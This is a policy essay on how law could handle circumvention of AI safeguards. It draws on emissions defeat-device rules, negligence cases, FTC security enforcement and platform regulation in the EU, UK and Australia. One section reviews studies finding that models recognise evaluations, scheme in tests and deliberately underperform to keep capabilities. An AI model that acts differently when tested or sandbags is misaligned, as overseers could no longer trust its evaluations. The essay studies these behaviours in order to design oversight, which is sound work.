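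All three are necessary. A filter that openly refuses suspicious requests is not a defeat device, because its behaviour is not concealed. A model that does badly on unfamiliar questions is not one either, because it has no discriminator.

Ferrara's clearest commercial example is Meta's entry on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare models' answers. In April 2025 a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" briefly ranked second, but the Llama-4 Maverick that Meta released was a different model. LMArena then revised its policies. Meta's entry was more like a specially built car sent to the laboratory than like Volkswagen's software, since neither model had to detect that it was being tested. A rule that the tester must use the released product would catch such a substitution, which a ban on test detection might miss.

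Ferrara's definition is also narrower than the law it borrows from. Volkswagen's temperature update was illegal even though it responded to the weather rather than the test and the German authority had reviewed it. An AI rule that required proof of detection and concealment would miss similar cases, such as a developer switching off a safeguard in long conversations to save money. A drafter would do better to follow the emissions laws and ask whether the safeguard weakens in normal use.

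#### Models that recognise evaluations

According to Ferrara, a discriminator can also arise during training without anyone installing it. Models learn from text that describes evaluations, and training then rewards whatever answers score well. Developers also keep tuning new models to the same published benchmarks.

The evidence that models can recognise evaluations is fairly strong. Needham and colleagues, whose results Ferrara reviews, asked models whether a given conversation was an evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Törnberg and Schimmel gave models standard audit questions about politics, and the models inferred in 94 percent of cases that they were talking to a researcher. These results come from older models.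 Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which suggests that the problem has grown.

It is less clear how recognition affects behaviour. Meinke and colleagues found that five of six models schemed in at least one of six test scenarios. Some deliberately did badly on mathematics questions to avoid losing capabilities. But when Xiong and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, deception fell by about 25 percent. The original prompts had made the models look worse than they would be in ordinary use. Ferrara, who reports no new experiments, accepts that some of the best-known results change considerably when researchers reword the prompt.

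For jailbreak tests, the danger may be smaller than these studies suggest. A realistic test uses the same messages a real attacker would send, so the model has little in the text to tell a test from an attack. The tester's account is a more obvious clue. A developer that knows which accounts belong to the regulator could apply stricter filters to them, or its monitoring could treat them differently by accident.

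A ban based on the developer's intent would catch deliberate special treatment, if anyone could prove it, but would miss a discriminator that arose in training. Even the emissions definitions would need editing, because they cover elements of design that sense something "for the purpose of" changing the controls, and a developer could argue that a pattern learned in training has no purpose. An AI rule should refer only to the effect. Intent can then determine the size of the penalty, but a developer who did not know about the problem would still have to fix it. Ferrara leaves open who should be liable for a defeat device that nobody deliberately installed.

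### Clauses for an AI standard

1. **Disclosure of test-dependent behaviour.** The developer lists every condition it knows of that makes a safeguard weaker or stronger, such as the type of account, the language or the length of the conversation, and justifies each one. It also reports how results change when the same requests look less like a test. Omitting a known condition is a breach in itself, as it was for Volkswagen. The developer may weaken a safeguard only to avoid an immediate and serious danger, only if it has no alternative, and never for most of normal use.

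2. **Undisclosed test items.** The regulator publishes its method and some examples but keeps the actual requests secret. Secrecy lasts only until the test if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can record every request that arrives. The regulator therefore needs to replace the items after each use, or have the developer agree not to keep them and check that it complies.

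3. **Testing of the deployed product.** Testers repeat part of the official test through ordinary accounts, which they buy without telling the developer. If the safeguard does worse there by more than chance would explain, the law presumes a defeat device and the developer has to show another cause. Testers repeat the comparison after any major update, since Volkswagen's second illegal device arrived in one.

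The third clause is difficult in practice because a developer with good monitoring will suspend an ordinary account that keeps sending forbidden requests. The law should protect the testers from any legal consequences, but they should record the suspension as a test result, because a real attacker would face it too.

When the two sets of results differ, testers need to find out why. Ferrara proposes keeping the task the same and changing one kind of clue at a time, such as the wording, the technical details of the connection, who the user appears to be, or signs of monitoring. If changing just one of them caused a large change in behaviour, that clue would be the likely trigger. The method works through a model's public interface, so testers do not need the developer's code. However, Ferrara has not yet validated it, and it would miss any trigger that nobody thought to vary. Requests to a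 chatbot do not lie on a scale, so regulators cannot draw a straight line between two of them, as EPA does between two temperatures. They will have to sample widely and keep changing what they sample.

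## Requiring reasonable care: what cybersecurity law offers

A test covers only the attacks its designers thought to include. A duty of care can cover the rest, but the developer has to work out in advance which precautions count as reasonable. American judges settled much of what "reasonable" means in cases about barges and tugs, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has spent two decades applying the idea to hacked companies.

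### Hand's test

In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving barges in New York harbour when six broke loose. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in one, the Anna C, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, because the man in charge had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. He found no general rule in the earlier cases, because the danger varied with the time and place. The owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of taking adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

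B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard in a crowded wartime harbour during the short working days of January. He remarked that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and left open whether someone also had to be aboard at night.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so for AI safeguards P is best read as the reduction in the probability of harm. Suppose a classifier costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion harm by half a percentage point. It reduces expected loss by $10 million a year (0.005 × $2 billion), twice its cost, so a developer that goes without it is careless. But if users find a bypass after three months and the developer never repairs it, the classifier reduces expected loss by only $2.5 million that year, half its cost.

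The second result alone should not excuse the developer from installing the classifier, because the developer could also have installed it and kept it working. Suppose bypasses appear after three, six and nine months, and each repair costs $500,000.

| What happens during the year | Cost | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass | $5 million | $10 million |
| Bypass after three months, no repair | $5 million | $2.5 million |
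| Three bypasses, each repaired in a week | $6.5 million | $9.4 million |
| Three bypasses, each repaired in two months | $6.5 million | $5 million |

The classifier is worth its cost only if repairs are quick, so the duty has to cover updating the classifier as well as installing it. The table assumes that the harm is equally likely all year and that a bypassed classifier stops nobody. The second assumption understates the classifier's value, since some attackers will not have heard of the bypass.

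The formula is harder to use in a real dispute. The $5 million classifier breaks even if it cuts the yearly risk by a quarter of a percentage point, but no existing test could show whether the true reduction is above or below that. A bypass rate isn't enough to determine this, because the risk also depends on how many people are trying and what they could do with the answers. The burden is uncertain too, since it should include false refusals to honest users. Courts therefore tend to look for easier evidence, such as what other firms do and what the defendant already knew.

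### Tugs without working radios

What other firms do is useful evidence, but it can't be the only test of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) considered a case in which most of an industry did too little. Two tugs were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of strengthening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. The tugs' masters had their own sets, but these weren't working, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor supervised the radios.

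Only one company on the coast routinely equipped its tugs with radios. Judge Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A good radio was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and the only way to get the weather warnings.

An AI developer therefore can't excuse a weak safeguard by showing that its competitors' are equally weak. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard relies on defences that other developers have already adopted, which is a milder version of that argument. The precedent is weaker support for requiring an expensive classifier with many false refusals, since the radio cost little and inconvenienced nobody. It is stronger support for requiring maintenance, since a broken radio was no better than none, and neither is a classifier that everyone knows how to get past.

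### How the FTC built up a standard

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress later limited "unfair" to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This resembles Hand's test, with the extra condition that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.

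The FTC began using the Act against companies with poor data security in 2005, and most of them settled. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council, reviewed 47 of the FTC's cases and found that together they form a body of "reasonable" practice. The companies' failings ranged from letting users share login details to neglecting reports of technical vulnerabilities.

The hotel company Wyndham contested the FTC's case against it. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, taking payment card details for more than 619,000 customers and causing at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham had not checked its network for the malware used in the first attack, and the hackers used it again in the second. Wyndham did not learn of the second attack for about two months, until customers complained of fraudulent charges.

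Another person's crime does not generally excuse a company from responsibility for harm it could foresee. On this ground, the Third Circuit in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) rejected Wyndham's argument that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is the victim of a crime. The court added that calling the second and third attacks on Wyndham unforeseeable would be particularly implausible.

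Wyndham also objected that nobody had told it which measures the law required. The court replied that it is enough if a company can foresee that its conduct might fail a cost-benefit test, and that the law need not be precise enough to remove every close call. The FTC had published a security guide in 2007, as well as earlier complaints about similar failings. The court thought these were useful warnings, but agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's settlement orders did little to explain what the law required. It did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable, because the appeal came before any trial.

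### When an order to be reasonable fails

The FTC had less success with LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, against company policy, which exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security firm downloaded the file in 2008 and used it to try to sell its services to LabMD. The FTC eventually ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

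The appeal court overturned the order. Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent, but held that a court could not enforce the order because it did not identify anything LabMD had to do or stop doing. Each violation could cost LabMD up to $41,484 a day, and a company facing such penalties is entitled to know what the order requires.

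In Judge Tjoflat's hypothetical enforcement case, the FTC tells a court that LabMD lacks measure "x", and two equally qualified experts disagree about whether a reasonable programme needs it. If the court orders "x" and it proves inadequate, the FTC asks for "y", and then for "z". The court would end up managing the company's security through a series of penalty hearings.

When users are adversarial, however, a safeguard has to develop as "x, then y, then z." The ruling allows this if the proper procedure is followed. A court may modify an injunction after giving the company notice and a chance to respond, but it may not add a requirement in the same hearing that decides whether to punish the company for lacking it. An AI statute could expressly allow the regulator to add measures to an order on short notice, with penalties only for later violations.

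Tjoflat suggested that a narrow order, telling LabMD to stop employees installing unauthorised programs, might have survived. Such an order would have been easy to enforce but would not have addressed a different kind of leak later. Regulators therefore need both a general duty, so that they can act on an attack nobody listed, and specific orders, so that each company knows what to do about it.

The decision put most of the FTC's existing data-security orders in doubt, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). In January 2020 the agency announced three changes, which Alston & Bird's *Cyber Alert January 17, 2020* (2020) traced through seven recent orders. New orders still required a comprehensive programme, but added specific measures to address the failings in each complaint, such as encryption, access controls or a system for installing security patches.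 The FTC also gained the power to approve the outside assessors who check the programme, and to reconsider that approval every two years. Consumer Finance Monitor (2020) explains that assessors must hand over the documents behind their conclusions, so they can no longer approve a programme without scrutinising it.

Some later orders deal with how a company responds to an attack. Illusory Systems, which ran a service for moving digital assets between blockchains, released code with a serious flaw in June 2022. Hackers began exploiting it just over a month later, and customers lost about $100 million. The FTC faulted the company for having no process for handling vulnerability reports, according to National Law Review. The order, described on the legal blog Inside Privacy, requires the company to have a way to quickly pause or limit the product. This requirement would be useful for AI too,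 because a developer can often switch off one capability long before it has repaired the safeguard around it.

The case against a company is much stronger if an outsider warned it about its weaknesses. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC alleged that a vendor told Illuminate Education, which stores school pupils' data, of "numerous" weaknesses as early as 2020, and that Illuminate failed to fix them. The FTC finalized its order in June 2026 (see National Law Review's *When "We Take Security Seriously" Isn't Enough* (2026)). Companies usually accept such orders in settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide whether the new wording is specific enough.

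### New York, Ohio and the European Union

Other lawmakers have tried to clarify the duty before anything goes wrong. The four laws below differ mainly in who decides what is reasonable and in what happens when attackers change their methods.

| Law | Who supplies the content | How it keeps up |
|---|---|---|
| New York's cybersecurity rule for financial firms | The firm's risk assessment, plus measures named by the regulator | Regular reassessment and testing |
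| Ohio's Data Protection Act | Recognised industry frameworks | The firm has a year to adopt each revision |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Courts and regulators, considering the "state of the art" | The standard moves with the technology |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The Act's essential requirements and technical standards | The manufacturer must find, fix and report vulnerabilities |

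New York's rule, in force since 2017, is mostly management-based. A bank or insurer must assess its own risks and build a programme around them, but the rule also requires some specific measures, including yearly penetration tests and, under 2023 amendments, wide use of multi-factor authentication. The firm's head of security may approve an alternative in writing if it is at least reasonably equivalent, and must review it every year. This lets a firm replace a measure that attackers have learned to defeat without waiting for the regulator to change the rule.

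Each year the firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of security must also sign a statement that the firm materially complied, or admit that it did not and give a timetable for fixing the problems. The FTC borrowed the idea of executive responsibility from New York for its revised orders. Signing makes it harder for an executive to claim later that they didn't know about a problem, though it doesn't make a safeguard work.

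Ohio's 2018 Act instead rewards businesses that keep and follow a written programme based on a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. These businesses have a defence to certain negligence claims after a data breach. The Act expressly sets no minimum standard, so a business that ignores it is no worse off than before.

The weakness of this safe harbour is that it relies on a standard that is updated slowly. NIST published version 1.1 of its framework in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024, and businesses then had another year to adopt the new version. The framework describes general functions such as detecting and responding to attacks, so its age matters less than it would for a list of products. For jailbreaks, though, a defence based on a document several years old would protect developers whose safeguards no longer work. Utah's similar 2021 law partly addresses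 this problem by denying the defence to a business that had actual notice of a threat and failed to act within a reasonable time, if the threat then caused the breach.

The EU's data protection law requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the data processing. It also expects organisations to test regularly whether their measures work. Because the state of the art changes, a company cannot rely indefinitely on measures that were adequate at launch, but because cost also counts, it need not always use the best measures available.

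In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice explained how this duty applies after an attack. Hackers had taken data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and one of those people sued. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove it was appropriate. The organisation also does not escape liability merely because a criminal caused the damage. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is sensible for AI too, since the developer has the logs, test results and internal warnings, which the injured person seldom has.

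The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, places a continuing duty on manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. They must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and handle new ones throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines don't cover the repair itself. The reporting duties have applied only since September 2026, and most of the rest begins in December 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

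Many jailbreaks would probably fall outside these reporting duties, because the Act concerns cybersecurity and a prompt can get a chatbot to describe a weapon without compromising any computer. But the distinction between a known flaw and an exploited one would work well for AI safeguards too. A developer's own testers may find hundreds of minor bypasses, and urgent reports about all of them would make it hard to spot the few that people are using to cause harm.

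### Do these duties reduce breaches?

The evidence is thin. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Where verification or enforcement was weak, compliance was less widespread and the security measures that firms adopted had gaps more often. That is a good reason to fund inspectors, but the comparison did not measure breach rates, so it does not show whether the measures stopped attackers.

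The best-known statistical result concerns the duty to disclose breaches rather than the duty to take reasonable care. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses differences in when American states adopted disclosure laws to estimate that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent on average. Some of that drop may have come from customers who protected themselves after a warning, so it doesn't show that companies became harder to attack. People who might be harmed by a chatbot whose safeguards have been bypassed usually can't protect themselves in the same way.

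Counting breaches before and after a law is also unreliable, because a duty to report makes more of them visible. Enforcement cases are no better, since regulators tend to hear about bad security after it has failed. An AI regulator that wants to know whether its duty works should start measuring how much effort it takes to bypass the main products' safeguards before the duty takes effect.

### When the user got round the safeguard

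AI developers can argue that the person harmed by a chatbot may be the one who bypassed its safeguards. Wyndham could not make this argument, because its customers had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI makes this argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers say he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings (The Decoder) and broke the terms of use, which forbid users to bypass safety measures (Storyboard18). In its filing, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable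 use, and/or improper use" of the product (PC Gamer).

"Unforeseeable" is the most important word in that list and the hardest to defend. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that forbids bypasses in its terms of use has evidently foreseen them. The number of warnings may also hurt OpenAI, because a developer whose system has responded to signs of danger 100 times has had repeated reason to consider a stronger response, such as ending the conversation or alerting someone. According to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the family's complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its product's emotionally engaging features would endanger minors without guardrails. These are allegations, and the full transcripts are under seal.

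The user's conduct can still reduce the compensation without defeating the whole claim. In Hand's case, the barge owner had carelessly left nobody aboard, so the court cut its compensation for the sinking by a third. Many American states similarly divide responsibility between a careless company and a careless user. A court would probably assign less responsibility to a distressed teenager than to an adult who spent a week looking for a jailbreak. If the user harms somebody else, the victim has broken no terms of use, and the question, as in *Wyndham*, is whether the developer should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it.

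Developers have two better defences than blaming the user. They can argue that the safeguard was reasonable and a skilled attacker defeated it anyway, which is often true, since the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested. They can also argue that the safeguard made no difference, because the user could have got the same help from an open-weight model or a library. A court can judge both defences on evidence about the safeguard and the harm, without deciding whether the user was a bad person.

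The American states have largely avoided the problem by suing over what OpenAI promised. Eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively presented harmful products as safe, particularly to parents. The states also point out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. Although circumvention helps the developer shift blame to the user in a negligence case, it helps the state in a deception case, because a safeguard that children can easily get round is evidence that the promise was false.

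Texas filed its own suit on 23 October. In *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the concerns credible but thinks several allegations lack robust evidence or face legal weaknesses. Even a strong deception case has a limited effect on safeguards, because a developer can comply by promising less. Negligence claims, like those Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the same month for three private plaintiffs, give developers a more direct reason to make the product safer.

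Legal scholars disagree about how effective negligence law can be for AI. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) concludes that developers who neglect leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to liability. It also finds considerable uncertainty about how courts will treat misuse by third parties, and that states are likely to differ. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that negligence is too hard to prove for AI, and that no lawsuit can collect damages for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. Weil favours strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes.

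Weil's second point is a serious problem for the $2 billion example. A developer with $200 million in assets and no insurance can lose at most $200 million, so for the developer, the classifier saves only $1 million a year and is not worth buying. For the worst harms, a duty of care therefore needs a regulator who can act before anyone is hurt.

### The five questions, for reasonable security

1. These laws treat the attacker as a hazard and the careless company as the party to correct. Criminal law deals with the hackers separately. The approach fits AI misuse fairly well, except where the attacker is also the customer and the victim.

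2. Attackers usually know first, followed by outsiders. Wyndham learned of two of its three breaches through complaints about fraudulent charges, and Illuminate allegedly had a vendor's warning that it did not act on. The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these laws that makes manufacturers report exploited flaws in their products within a day.

3. The duty itself adapts at once, because a precaution can become reasonable the day after a new attack appears. Enforcement is much slower. Ten years passed between the download of LabMD's file and the ruling that cancelled the FTC's order.

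4. Companies pay for security programmes, assessors and lawyers. Customers pay when security fails, through fraud and lost privacy, and honest users put up with extra login steps. Uncertainty about what the law requires is a further cost, and it probably falls hardest on small firms without specialist lawyers.

5. Nobody has good evidence that a general duty of care made successful attacks rarer. The estimate for disclosure laws is encouraging but modest, and it measures identity theft, not breaches.

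### Making the duty usable for AI

Developers should have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable bypasses, and keep those precautions working, for as long as they offer the model. They should also have to show that they did so, as under EU data protection law. A bypass alone should not prove a breach of this duty, because developers would then have a strong reason not to look for bypasses.

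What the developer knew should carry a lot of weight. A new technique may excuse the developer for a short time, but after a credible report, the relevant evidence is how quickly it investigated, limited the affected capability and repaired the flaw. The statute should also provide that a user's circumvention is no defence if the developer left open a technique it knew about or would have found with reasonable testing. The user's own fault could still reduce any damages they recover.

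A safe harbour could give smaller developers some certainty by protecting those that follow a published framework. As in Utah, the protection should end if the developer ignores a specific warning. It should cover only claims for damages, so that the regulator could still order a developer to repair a safeguard that no longer worked, even if the developer had followed every step in the framework.

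## Requiring platforms to manage evasion: what content moderation law offers

A large social media platform faces evasion every day from its own account holders, who repost videos it has deleted, return after a ban or lie about their age. Most of these people are ordinary customers, so platforms' experience is probably closer to a chatbot provider's than anything in emissions or security law. A firm that suffers a data breach, for example, may face a determined attacker only a few times in its existence.

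### Three answers to what a platform owes

Section 230, which helped defeat the government's case against eBay, dates from 1996. The year before, a New York court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A service that never looked at its users' posts therefore faced less legal risk than one that moderated them. Congress removed that disincentive by barring courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Section 230 separately protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. Its exceptions include federal criminal law and copyright.

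American federal law therefore imposes no general duty to moderate, and a platform that lets banned users return the next day usually breaks no law. Section 230's protection may not help AI developers much, because a chatbot composes its own answers, and the two politicians who wrote the section have said it does not cover those answers. But the Prodigy problem arises under any AI rule that leaves a developer worse off for having looked for bypasses.

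The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They go through a yearly cycle:

1. The platform assesses the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content. It must consider how deliberate manipulation, including fake accounts and automated use, affects those risks. It must also do an assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.
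2. It adopts reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. The European Commission publishes guidelines for some of them, and is now revising those on elections to deal with generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026).
3. An independent auditor, whom the platform pays, reports on whether it has complied. If the report is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

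The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue. This management-based rule, with its outside check, makes platforms think about evaders every year. Its weakness is that the auditor mostly judges the platform against a plan the platform wrote, and the Act doesn't define how much evasion is too much. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. One case is weak evidence, but specific duties like these are probably easier to enforce than a duty to mitigate risk effectively.

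On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the Commission's list of services under stricter rules (BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026)). Services have four months to comply once listed, so nobody has yet seen an audit of how a chatbot provider handles jailbreaks under the Act.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires risk assessments and proportionate measures, but gives platforms more certainty. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice, and a platform that takes the measures in a code counts as complying with the corresponding duty. A platform may use other measures if it records how they meet the duty. Following a code gives stronger protection than the safe harbours in American security law, which mostly help against private lawsuits, because it also binds the regulator. If users learn to evade a measure in the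 code, the platform still complies until Ofcom changes the code, which requires a consultation and then Parliament's approval.

### Christchurch and the limits of matching

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. According to Facebook, fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, and the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. About 4,000 people saw the video before Facebook removed it.

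In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video, blocking more than 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them. Its controls therefore stopped about 80 percent of the copies it found, and roughly 300,000 got onto the site. The share stopped was lower if Facebook missed some copies. Facebook also found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people had altered the video to get past the controls, and others had shared edited versions without meaning to evade anything.

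Platforms find copies by computing a *hash*, a short code derived from a file, and comparing it with the hashes of forbidden files. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it catches only exact copies. A *perceptual hash* changes only slightly after a small edit to the picture. Facebook's PDQ, released later in 2019, gives each still image a 256-bit code. Software typically treats two images as a match if their codes differ by 31 or fewer bits.

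If unrelated images had random 256-bit codes, they would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A difference of 31 bits is about 12 standard deviations below that average, so false matches would almost never happen, but real images are less random. A platform that raises the threshold to catch more heavily altered copies will also block more innocent pictures, just as an AI safeguard that is tightened to catch more misuse will also refuse more legitimate requests.

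Matching cannot detect new material at any threshold. It could not have stopped the original broadcast, because nobody had a copy to match. Facebook relied on classifiers to detect new material, but they did not flag the video. The company said it had too few similar examples to train them on. Matching also ignores context, so it treats a news report and a tribute to the killer alike if they contain the same footage.

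Matching does let platforms share what they learn. Facebook gave the hashes of the 800 versions to an industry database so that other platforms could block the same uploads. AI developers could share known jailbreaks in the same way. The benefit would be smaller, because a user can reword a jailbreak until it has little in common with the original text, and the model writes a new forbidden answer each time. A shared collection would be more useful for training classifiers than as a list of banned phrases.

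Legal responses came at very different speeds. Australia took less than three weeks to make it a crime for a platform to leave such videos up too long. Ofcom proposed adding matching for terrorist material to its codes in June 2025, more than six years after the attack. In 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, took the provider of Telegram to court for allegedly failing to detect and remove pro-terror material, including videos of mass shootings.

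### Age checks in Britain

Since July 2025, services available in the UK have had to keep children away from pornography, and from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, with "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom judges a method by four criteria:

- *Technical accuracy*: the method determines age correctly under test conditions.
- *Robustness*: it also works in the varied conditions of actual use.
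- *Reliability*: it gives consistent results and relies on trustworthy evidence.
- *Fairness*: it does not work much worse for some groups of people than for others.

Ofcom lists methods that can qualify, such as matching a face to photo ID or estimating age from a face, and rejects a user's own statement of age. It sets no minimum score. For robustness, it expects providers to deal with circumvention methods that are easily accessible to children and that children might reasonably use. This limit is sensible because it covers tricks that spread around a school without expecting a website to defeat an expert.

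The best-known effect of the British rules was a surge in the use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Proton VPN reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400 percent within hours of the deadline. Such a percentage can be large simply because few people normally sign up in an hour, and the company has a commercial interest in reporting high demand. Ofcom's figures show the scale better. Daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to over 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 by November.

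These figures do not show how many of the new users were children. Many were probably adults who did not want to give a pornography site their identity documents. Better age checks would not have stopped either group, because sites do not run the check on visitors who appear to be abroad. Ofcom forbids platforms from encouraging children to use VPNs to avoid age checks, but it does not require platforms to block VPNs, which have many legitimate uses.

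### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, certain social media platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. The law has no penalties for children or their parents. Before it took effect, the regulator, eSafety, told platforms to stop children from bypassing the restrictions with false ages, new accounts or other workarounds, and warned that a self-declared age was not enough.

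Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and over 300,000 more by March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). The regulator cautions that the figures count accounts rather than children, since one child may have several accounts and some were inactive. Survey results are less impressive.

| Measure | Before the rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 8 to 15 with an account, according to parents | 49.7 percent | 31.3 percent |
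| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account, in the later survey of families | 52.4 percent | 42.1 percent |
| Children aged 10 to 15 using social media, with or without an account | 85.9 percent | 81.5 percent |

The first row comes from eSafety's poll of 898 parents in January and February. The second comes from its larger evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026), which surveyed families before the rule and again in March and April. CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* gives the figures for overall use and notes that the main analysis covered 803 children. The poll's results may look better partly because parents know less than they think. In the evaluation, the share of parents unaware of their child's recent social media use rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Shows Limited Early Impact* (Pandey,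 2026) describes a separate study of 408 adolescents that also found little immediate change, with more than 85 percent of under-16s still using social media after six months.

Most teenagers did not need to outwit the platforms. Among children who kept an account, 50.2 percent said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 percent said that it had guessed their age wrongly. Another common reason was that the account gave a false age of 16 or over (37.1 percent). VPNs and help from parents were less common. eSafety suggests that children had little need for workarounds because keeping an account was easy, so evasion may well rise once the checks improve.

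Some platforms also let children repeat the same age check until they passed. If a check wrongly passes a 15-year-old 10 percent of the time, and attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Repeated estimates of one person's face are not independent, so the real figure would differ, but a check that is accurate on a single attempt can be weak if users can retry it freely. A chatbot has the same weakness if it lets a user keep rephrasing a refused request.

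By March eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The regulator says it judges whether a platform has taken "reasonable steps" by looking at everything the platform has done, rather than by applying a prescriptive test. This gives platforms room to choose their methods, but it makes a breach hard to prove. In *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, eSafety explains that showing some children still have accounts is not enough. The Commissioner later told senators who asked why nobody had paid a fine that eSafety cannot simply issue one (eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*).

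In June 2026 the Australian government proposed doubling the maximum penalty to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that app stores and companies that supply age checks would also have to produce evidence. The power to demand documents seems more useful than the larger fine, since the regulator's main difficulty has been proving breaches.

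### Grok and AI-made sexual images

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Shortly afterwards, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests.

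Few of these users needed a jailbreak. The episode mostly shows what happens when a safeguard is missing or weak, and a law aimed at people who circumvent safeguards would have done little about it.

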